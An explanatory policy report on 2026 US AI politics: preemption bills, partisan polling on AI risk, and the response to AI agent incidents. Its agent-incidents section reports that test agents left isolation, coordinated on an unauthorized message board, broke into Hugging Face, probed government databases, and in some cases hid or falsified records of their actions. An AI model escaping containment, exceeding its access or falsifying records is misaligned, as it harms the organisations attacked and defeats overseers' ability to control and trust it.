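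The change removes most of what the industry hoped to gain, because companies would take on federal duties and still have to follow the strictest state law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the revision and that Trahan might proceed without him. The new version would also require companies to report more kinds of safety incidents and to disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI systems.

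In a Democratic House, Trahan could lose Obernolte's support and still pass the bill, but it would need the signature of a president who had spent a year trying to weaken state AI laws. She had not released the full text of the new version by the end of November, and she will have to introduce it as a new bill because H.R. 9925 expires with the old Congress in January. At the debate on 1 December, Butler did not expect a president to sign an AI law within a year, Fiefia doubted that Congress could pass a comprehensive one in that time, and Schruers expected some movement but was unsure how far it would go. Until Congress acts, the states' frontier laws remain valid, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

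## Whether Republicans and Democrats have divided over AI risk

Republicans led the attempts to preempt state AI laws, and other Republicans did much to defeat those attempts. Disagreement within a party is political, but it is not partisan polarization. Legislators, voters and party leaders have divided by party to different degrees, and Republican and Democratic voters who agree on one question about AI often disagree on another.

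### State legislatures before ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on the early years comes from *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026). In December 2021 they invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey on AI policy, and 129 offices in 44 states responded. They also found five AI regulations that states had enacted between 2019 and 2022, and studied the testimony, speeches and votes on four of them.

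Sixty-five percent of legislators wanted to start regulating AI at once rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties differed much more over what government should do. Most Republicans preferred lighter oversight, and only 38 percent chose formal regulation, compared with 67 percent of Democrats. They also judged some uses of AI very differently. Half the Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans, and 65 percent of Democrats thought the same of autonomous weapons, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. The parties hardly differed on self-driving cars.

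About 2 percent of the legislators responded, and those who did were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The sample included roughly 43 Democrats, so one Democrat's answer moves the party's figure by more than two points, and a six-point gap could easily be chance. Gaps of 30 points are probably real among the people who answered, but no legislators from California or Texas responded, and the survey took place a year before ChatGPT was released.

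From the four laws, Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can trigger a partisan fight: how a bill's sponsors define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part, and which established policy field the bill falls into.

In 2019 Idaho legislators considered a bill on software that estimates whether a defendant can safely go free before trial. The Republican sponsor's original version required proof that such tools were free of bias. Opponents denied that there was racial bias to correct, or said that the existing bail system was worse. The bill passed unanimously after the sponsor dropped that requirement and asked only that the public be able to inspect how the tools work. In Illinois, support also depended on what the law required. In 2019 legislators from both parties agreed that employers must notify job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to assess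 their video interviews. Two years later, a group of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some of those employers to report the race of applicants and hires.

Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote, but its 2022 law pausing purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools had Republican support. Ten insurance associations opposed the 2021 bill or sought large exemptions, a dozen civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. Six academics spoke for the facial recognition bill, the industry sent two opposing witnesses, and the technology's users were divided. Including schools also kept it from becoming an ordinary policing bill. Jacobson and colleagues call this choice of policy area "subsystem shopping".

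These comparisons are suggestive, but the two Colorado bills differed in topic, witnesses and remedy, so nobody can tell which difference won over the Republicans. Studying only enacted laws also leaves out bills that failed because of party conflict.

The Idaho case partly supports the critics of risk language. The parties agreed once the sponsor had shifted the focus from who the software harms to whether outsiders can inspect it. Commercial interests were also involved, since the trade association for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, helped draft the bill. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accepted weak rules to prevent stronger ones and Democrats accepted them as a first step.

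### Concern about AI

Surveys since then have measured at least four things, including concern about AI, support for safety rules, opinions of AI companies, and trust in each party to handle AI. Someone may fear AI, want strict rules, dislike OpenAI and trust neither party. A partisan gap on one measure doesn't imply a gap on the others.

The longest survey series on concern about AI comes from Pew Research Center, which asks whether people are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 37 percent were more concerned than excited in 2021, 52 percent in 2023, and 52 percent again in June 2026. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) breaks the series down by party up to 2025. Tech Brew (2025) reports that Republicans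 were about 15 points more concerned than Democrats in 2021, which puts Republicans at about 46 percent that year.

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | about 46% | 59% | 50% |
| Democrats | 31% | 46% | 51% |
| Gap | about 15 points | 13 points | 1 point |

Between 2021 and 2025, the share of Republicans concerned about AI rose from about 46% to 50%, and the share of Democrats rose from about 31% to 51%. The gap between the parties shrank from about 15 points to 1, so the rise in concern is not evidence of polarization.

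The middle column shows that a national average can hide opposite changes in the two parties. Between 2023 and 2025 the overall figure barely changed, from 52 to 50 percent, but Republican concern fell by 9 points while Democratic concern rose by 5. Democratic concern passed Republican concern in 2025. If both trends continued, the gap would open again, with Democrats more worried.

Polls in 2026 suggest that Republicans and Democrats have divided over AI risk, although they asked about the pace of AI development rather than risk itself. In July, YouGov found that 68 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, asked whether AI was developing too fast. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said yes, as reported in the Los Angeles Times'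 *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Between the two polls, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and some Republicans may have followed him. But because different pollsters ran the two polls, the difference in results is weak evidence that opinion changed over those three months.

Polls about human extinction show a similar pattern. In the summer of 2023, three in four members of each party told YouGov that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race (Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023)). In April 2025, 60 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans told University of Massachusetts Amherst pollsters that AI will threaten the future of humanity. By the autumn of 2026, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, according to an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most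 Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The levels are not comparable, because people need much less conviction to say that AI "could eventually" threaten humanity than to see a "high risk". The gap between the parties grew from zero to 7 to 16 points, which may be a trend or may only reflect the stronger wording.

These gaps are still small by the standards of American politics. In YouGov's July poll, the parties differed by 12 points on the speed of AI and by 54 points on a large increase in military spending, which 65 percent of Republicans and 11 percent of Democrats favored.

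Opinion has recently shifted along age lines about as much as along party lines. McClain and Park report that the share of adults under 30 who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2026, with most of the increase after 2024. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of all adults who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 percent in a year, and from 36 to 47 percent among the youngest adults.

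### Support for safety rules

Majorities of both parties have consistently wanted rules on AI. In a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults in mid-2025, 84 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats supported government certification of AI systems (RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025)). Respondents also judged arguments against regulation, and most found some merit in the argument that it could stifle innovation. In a Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technological competition, 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans would keep safety rules even if they slowed AI development.

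The University of Massachusetts pollsters found a wider gap on strict regulation, which 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans favored. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) say the difference was no longer significant once they accounted for race, education, income, age and ideology. But because conservatives are mostly Republicans and liberals mostly Democrats, adjusting for ideology removes much of the party difference itself, so the result is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

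Voters divide more along party lines when a poll question ties AI rules to an older dispute. In May 2026, 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans put protecting the public before promoting innovation, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). But in the same poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) likewise describes a clear partisan difference when voters had to choose between stricter rules and keeping the lead over China, though most voters overall chose the rules. This fits the account by Jacobson and colleagues, since cooperation with foreign governments has a long partisan history and safety testing does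 not.

### AI companies, and whom to trust with them

The parties have moved apart more clearly in their opinion of AI companies. In the Axios Harris poll, which ranks the reputations of the 100 most visible companies in America each year, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The Washington Times (2026), which reported the figures, says the gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X, with Republicans more favorable. In the same poll, 35 percent of Democrats and 44 percent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved in the past year, so the newspaper exaggerates when it claims that Democrats have almost no favorable view of AI companies.

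Pew found a similar pattern. In 2024, 60 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the share had fallen to 53 percent among Republicans and risen to 65 percent among Democrats. Most Republicans still distrusted the companies, though, and Gallup found that the share of Republicans with at least some trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 41 to 35 percent between 2025 and 2026. This was the fastest decline of any group, although Republicans remained the most trusting.

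Republicans had less confidence than Democrats in the US government's ability to regulate AI effectively in 2024, but more in 2026. The share with little or no confidence fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats. The presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump between those surveys, which is a much simpler explanation for the reversal than a shift in views about AI. Anderson and Bishop add that in March 2025 Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union than the United States to regulate AI.

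Neither party has gained a reputation for handling AI well, and poll results on this question depend heavily on the options offered. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in April which party would do better, 51 percent chose the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Among Republicans, 84 percent picked their own party. The AP-NORC poll let people choose neither party or both, and only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats preferred their own. Roughly three in ten of each chose neither. A forced choice thus makes the public look more partisan on AI than it is. Although 67 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of Trump's performance on AI, this had not led to much trust in the Democrats.

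### Jobs, use and belief

Some apparent differences between the parties come from the kinds of jobs their voters hold. In *The Politics of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bloom and Makridis (2026) used Gallup's panel of American workers to study who uses AI on the job. In the first quarter of 2026, 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans used it frequently. The gap became statistically insignificant when Bloom and Makridis compared people with the same level of education. When they also compared people in the same occupations and industries, Republicans used AI slightly more. Most of the difference exists because Democrats are more likely to hold jobs in which AI is useful.

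Perceived danger to jobs was the exception. Through 2025, Republicans and Democrats did not measurably differ in how likely they thought AI was to displace jobs, but by early 2026 a gap of 4.2 points had appeared that education and occupation did not explain. The gap is small and recent, and it could disappear in another quarter's data. It is interesting mainly because beliefs seem to have begun to diverge by party while behavior still follows occupation.

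Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues studied such beliefs directly in a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada, published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. They asked how AI would affect prices, product quality and employment, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by patterns in their answers, and found four sets of beliefs, ranging from strong optimism to a sense of threat. Dolan (2026) summarizes the results in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*.

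These beliefs predicted which policies people wanted. Respondents who felt threatened favored measures to slow or stop job losses, including restrictions on businesses. Optimists favored retraining and help for workers who change industries. The groups also correlated with existing political preferences, so Borwein and her colleagues conclude that politicians could easily turn AI into a partisan issue. A single survey can't show that they will. It also can't show whether party loyalty produces the beliefs or the beliefs come first.

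The two studies are compatible, since one mostly covers what people do with AI and the other what they expect from it. Together they suggest that a partisan fight over AI is more likely to start over work and income than over extinction. The autumn's ABC poll supports this. Two-thirds of Democrats but only 36 percent of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality. That 30-point gap was nearly twice the gap on extinction.

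### What moved conservatives in a focus group

Concern about catastrophe can still depend on who gives the warning. The research firm Engagious tested this in July and August 2026 with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to a script to show which sentences they liked. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not name a sponsor, but its advice on building a "compelling narrative" for guardrails would be most useful to a client who wants regulation.

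In their July script, the researchers argued that people should worry about catastrophic risk because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the break-in. Engagious reports that the account had a sizable effect, and that participants stopped treating warnings of future dangers as scaremongering.

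The result fits Trippenbach and colleagues' suggestion that people need an example before they can take a danger seriously, but it is a weak test of that suggestion. Engagious did not report the number of participants or any scores. It also changed other parts of the script, for instance by admitting that the subject sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not be the only cause of the result.

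Participants in the first round supported the proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing, incident reports, a way to switch off AI in a crisis, and state laws where Congress did nothing. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" because they mistrusted bureaucrats. Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that officials would enforce them badly. Some conservative men worried that regulation would bind the United States but not China. Most of these men wanted a binding international agreement, which was unexpected given the Fox News result.

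### How AI safety got a party label

Voters often take their position on a new issue from politicians they already support. The Trump administration began signaling its position on AI safety early in 2025. At an international summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety, adding, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." The administration soon turned the government's AI Safety Institute, founded under Biden, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

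In October 2025 David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear as part of a strategy of regulatory capture, and blamed the company for the wave of state laws. He was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, about Clark's fear of the technology he was helping to build. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks was accusing Anthropic of wanting rules that it could afford to follow but smaller competitors could not.

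Sacks's accusation that AI safety laws favor large companies over startups fits the laws in question poorly. Regulation can have that effect, because the cost of lawyers and auditors weighs more heavily on a small firm than a large one. But most of the duties in SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, do not apply to the startups Sacks said he was defending. Several of Anthropic's largest competitors had also fought the stricter SB 1047, which would be odd if such laws mainly protected large companies. Still, Sacks was asking who gains from talk of danger, as left-wing critics of the industry do. His accusation made the subject more political, even though he used it to argue for less regulation.

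The dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 was more serious. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to The Washington Times, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Trump also called Anthropic a radical left company, explicitly giving its position a partisan label.

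The argument was over whether a company or an elected government decides how the military and the police may use AI, rather than over catastrophic risk in the sense of the state laws. Each side could claim to be defending democracy, since Anthropic wanted to protect citizens from surveillance and the administration objected to a private firm setting limits on the armed forces. Jacobson and colleagues had found that military and police uses were among the most divisive subjects in their survey of legislators, so this dispute was likely to split people along party lines.

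The quarrel's effect on voters is hard to see. Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of Anthropic's reputation differed by only 1 point in the 2026 Axios Harris ranking, and the company placed 15th, far above OpenAI at 68th. Perhaps few people had followed the quarrel, or it may have kept Anthropic from gaining favor with Republicans as its competitors did. Harris had not ranked the company before, so there is no earlier score to compare.

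Trump linked the issue to Democrats before their own leaders took it up. In December 2025 Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, declined to take a position on blocking state AI laws because the question "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet", according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). Later that week the advocacy group Demand Progress published a poll in which 56 percent of Democratic voters wanted him and his Senate counterpart to fight efforts to block state AI laws.

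### Between the parties or within them

At the end of 2026, the division over whether to regulate AI was deeper within the Republican Party than between the parties. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans split about evenly on whether AI was developing too fast. In the ABC poll, 51 percent of them called AI good for society and 47 percent called it bad. Republicans were too evenly divided for their party to be one side of a polarized conflict, whatever its leaders say.

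Republican politicians are divided too. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 that developers submit their most advanced systems to federal testing before release. Steve Bannon signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Marsha Blackburn turned against the moratorium, and Doug Fiefia defied the White House in Utah. These Republicans tend to distrust large technology companies and worry about children, workers and states' powers. They want stricter rules than the president does, and the 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium showed that they could win.

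The rebels do not clearly speak for Trump's most loyal voters. In the Fox News poll of April 2026, 57 percent of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement had a favorable view of AI, compared with 53 percent of all Republicans. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign of a populist revolt against AI. Republican voters are closer to the rebels on preemption. At most 20 percent of Republicans would bar states from regulating AI, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*. The institute favors regulation, and it offered respondents compromise answers, which lowered support for a complete ban on state regulation. Even so, opinion in the party evidently does not match the administration's policy.

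Democrats agree more in their worries about AI than on policy. Three-quarters think AI is moving too fast, but a Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 after prominent Democrats in Congress campaigned against it, and Lori Trahan's preemption plan drew opposition from progressives in her party.

The parties have divided more clearly over whom to trust than over what to do. Democrats have become the more suspicious party, and their confidence in AI companies and in the government's ability to regulate them is now 12 or 13 points lower than Republicans'. That could make the parties' agreement on rules fragile. Democrats who want safety tests may oppose letting this administration run them, and Republicans who want them may still reject them if they come in a Democratic bill or an agreement with foreign governments.

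## The AI agent incidents of summer 2026 and the political response

AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, though nobody had told them to attack anyone. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their agents had also left test environments and hacked other organizations.

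The July break-in reached Congress before specialists had finished studying it. A Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act cited it that same week, a month before the main outside review came out. Politicians often leave engineering failures to engineers. An inquiry finds the cause and the manufacturer fixes it, and few voters form an opinion.

### What the outside reviewers could do

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, published their review on 26 August. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*, the reviewers found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some also looked for ways to hide or falsify records of what they had done. The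 reviewers found successful falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, but described them as small in scale.

OpenAI disclosed that it had been unaware of the break-in for about a week. In late September it announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. The decision was probably expensive, but OpenAI's managers made it and could reverse it.

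METR and Redwood had no power to make OpenAI change anything either, and they could establish what the agents had done only from material that OpenAI held. Their review mattered politically because members of Congress used it.

### Congress, the regulators and the president

On 15 September ten members of the House, seven Democrats and three Republicans, asked the leaders of both parties to advance AI legislation quickly. The members cited the review as evidence that Congress could not rely on the companies' "self-selected public reporting" of incidents. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that a week earlier the Republican senator Josh Hawley had begun a Senate investigation of the break-in.

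Advocacy groups made more specific demands in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding safety standards set by "the government, not AI companies", mandatory independent audits, and federal rules that set a minimum rather than a maximum. The signatories included safety organizations such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, but also Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. They called the risks "catastrophic and plausibly existential" and concluded that elected government should take charge, the opposite of what critics of risk language would expect.

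House Speaker Mike Johnson, who controlled which bills reached the House floor, thought lawmakers should defer to developers' expertise. He told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people building AI, and that any regulation had to be a partnership with the industry, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. Days later he cancelled a day of votes, and the House left early for a recess that would last through the midterm elections.

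On 14 September President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His argument would leave decisions to one elected official, whereas Johnson's would leave them to companies. Voters can remove a president, so this isn't delegation in Flinders and Buller's sense, but it would give Congress and the states no part in the decisions.

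Trump also argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies, and that new restrictions could help China. His adviser David Sacks said that existing laws would punish careless companies. Safety advocates replied, according to The News' *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, that those laws apply only after the damage is done. American hacking law also fits the July break-in poorly, because it mainly punishes people who intend to break in, and these agents acted without a human order. Negligence lawsuits fit such a case better, but they also come only after the damage.

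By then the companies were asking for binding federal rules. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion article hostile to the largest developers, adds that OpenAI had dropped its opposition to California's safety bills. It also describes a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into how OpenAI, Anthropic and others contained their agents and what they told the public. The FTC had been working on the inquiry for several weeks when it disclosed it on 30 September, and it plans to demand evidence and testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. METR's testimony could reveal facts that the companies have kept private, but the prospect of a summons may also make outside reviewers more cautious.

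AI Central reports that OpenAI's agents had spent months probing government databases, including that of Australia's national health system. The Australian parliament held a hearing about the Medicare portal. The UN Security Council also heard a briefing on AI, but the United States can veto its decisions.

### The White House Accord, clause by clause

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

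The Western Journal, a conservative site, quotes most of the accord's text in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord has four "layers of controls and audits" and two closing provisions.

| Clause | What the signatories agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats; keep them from hacking | Which results would oblige a company to stop |
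| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | How independent the team is of managers who want a release |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Who appoints the auditor, and how much it may see |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive the reports | Whether anyone outside the company learns the results |
| Standards | Meet regularly to set standards and best practices | Whether anyone else takes part |
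| Legal force | Turning these steps into law "may make sense" over time | When, and for which companies |

In the first clause, the signatories responded directly to the summer's events by promising that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". They did not define "robust" controls or "alignment", a term AI researchers usually use to mean that a model pursues the goals its developers intend. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore test for different dangers by different methods, and both could say they had kept the agreement.

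The wording is also weak. The signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* was written by someone who used to negotiate binding agreements for the government committee that reviews foreign investment. It argues that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could show that a company had violated a commitment worded that way. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet. The text is slightly firmer than this suggests, because near the end the signatories wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it.

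That sentence may have some legal value. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies explains that the FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and that a company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers. The FTC would have a fairly simple case against a signatory that falsely announced it had hired an independent auditor. The case would be much harder if the company had not hired one after a year, because the accord has no deadlines and the company could reply that it still intended to. The FTC also could not object to a lax audit unless the company had claimed the audit was strict.

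Mehta said that the independent evaluators would work inside the companies. Sanger (2026) went further in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, writing that outside experts would be embedded in development and have the power to blow the whistle. The clause on auditors provides for neither that access nor that power. OpenAI and Anthropic had separately promised embedded evaluators in September, and commentators may have combined the two promises.

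Sanger's main comparison is with the voluntary pledges that President Biden obtained from many of the same companies in July 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those pledges, told him that the Biden administration knew they would not be enough, so it followed them with an executive order, which Trump later overrode. Buchanan is not a neutral source, because he has consulted for Anthropic, but the sequence of events is on record. The 2023 pledges were a first step towards government oversight. Trump, however, ordered a voluntary system in June 2026 under which the government would examine frontier models before release, then gave the companies more of the work in September.

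AI Central argues that the accord protects the largest companies, which gave up almost nothing because they already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If Congress later turns the four layers into law, smaller competitors will have to build all of this from scratch. A law with revenue thresholds like those in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would spare startups most of that cost. But the signatories wrote of "every company" that trains and deploys frontier models. Very few companies train these models but many deploy them, so a law that broad could burden smaller competitors in the way AI Central describes.

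### Did the accord take AI safety out of politics?

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". Each of the four layers leaves decisions with a company or someone it works with. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, welcomed the outside auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency rather than to the company's leaders. An official would then learn about a failed audit and have to answer to the public for ignoring it, whereas the signed version has the auditors report failures to a board committee, which may keep them private.

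The accord was therefore an attempt at depoliticization, but, like the pacing proposals, it covered decisions that government had never made. It repealed no law, and it didn't stop a vote in the House, where members had already gone home to campaign. Its main political use was as an argument against legislation, because the administration could now point to safeguards the industry had accepted voluntarily.

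Some commentators welcomed it on those terms. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, joked that the companies had agreed "not to give the public a voice". He also pointed out that the text does not mention slowing down, although Amodei, Altman and Musk had all endorsed some form of slowdown two weeks earlier.

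The accord did not quiet the dispute. On the day of the signing, a legal non-profit in California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and the FTC disclosed its inquiry a day later. Other plaintiffs had already sued the companies for allegedly coordinating to slow AI down. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that the regular meetings planned in the accord may raise similar antitrust concerns. Judges could thus end up deciding how far companies may cooperate on safety, without guidance from Congress.

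### A new name and a new task force

Trump also signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in executive branch communications. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of an era. The order requires officials to draft a legal definition of the new term within 60 days, but it does not alter older documents or existing statutes. Crowell & Moring cite a poll in which 53 percent preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 percent "super intelligence".

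The new name could confuse public debate. If officials use it for any AI, including the chatbot on a government website, the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence would sound absurd. The administration said it changed the name because the old term no longer captured what the technology could do, and there is no sign that Trump intended the confusion.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States in the lead. Director of national intelligence Jay Clayton heads it with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael and federal personnel office director Scott Kupor. They have 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Trump told them to work with consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and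 AI companies. These groups are a broader mix than the accord's signatories, who were all executives apart from Trump, but they don't include unions or state governments.

Ferguson is in an awkward position because his agency is investigating the companies and is the most likely enforcer of the promises they made in the accord, while he will also help write advice on how the government should treat them. According to AI Central, he has publicly described the companies' safety campaign as a strategy to shut out competitors. That view might make him a tougher investigator, but it might equally make him reluctant to recommend the safety rules that the companies say they want.

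### The caucus and the next Congress

On 19 November, members of the House formed the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a voluntary group with no power to issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor. Its three chairs are George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists the July break-in and three similar incidents at Anthropic as reasons for founding it.

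Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counts seven Republicans among the caucus's 26 founding members and finds the number notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. Including the chairs, eight of the 29 members are Republicans. Three of them represent Utah, where the White House killed a Republican's AI bill in February. Zoe Lofgren, who led the House Democrats opposed to SB 1047, also joined. However, joining carries little political risk, and the caucus has not yet had to agree on a bill.

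The caucus plans to support safety legislation, and to call in developers, outside experts and officials to brief Congress when something goes wrong. The developers' briefings would depend on what they are willing to disclose. The caucus also wants to involve members who don't sit on the committees that handle AI. Whitesides rejected what he called a false choice between "doing nothing and banning AI altogether". On the same day, Beyer, Sara Jacobs of California and Celeste Maloy, one of the Utah Republicans, published a plan for a broad safety bill, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

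Democrats will control both chambers from January, which gives them the subpoena power that the caucus lacks. According to Lau and colleagues, the Democrats plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. They haven't agreed on who should do it. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become speaker, had declined to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own authority. Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee of both chambers, lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked for mandatory incident reports and for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

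The investigations and lawsuits did the most to widen the group of people with a say, because senators, regulators and judges can demand evidence from companies that did not choose them. The letters and the caucus brought more people into the argument but gave them no power over developers. The accord and Johnson's appeal to expertise both narrowed the group, since they left safety to the companies. OpenAI made the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra on its own. The Super Intelligence Force may consult widely, but four officials appointed by the president will write its report.

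Nearly all these people were arguing about how to make AI safe and who should check. Officials said little about ownership or about whether to build more powerful systems at all. A Reuters/Ipsos survey published on 22 September found that three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage. By early December politicians had more ways to find out what the developers had done, but Congress had not given anyone new power to stop them.

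## AI in the 2026 elections

On 3 November 2026, Americans elected a new House of Representatives, a third of the Senate and 36 state governors. Donors from the AI industry, divided into two rival networks, spent tens of millions of dollars on candidates. In dozens of communities, voters also decided whether to restrict data centers, which house the computers that run AI systems. The donors cared about regulation but seldom mentioned it to voters. The debate over data centers was far more public, but much of it was about water, power bills and noise.

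### Two networks of donors

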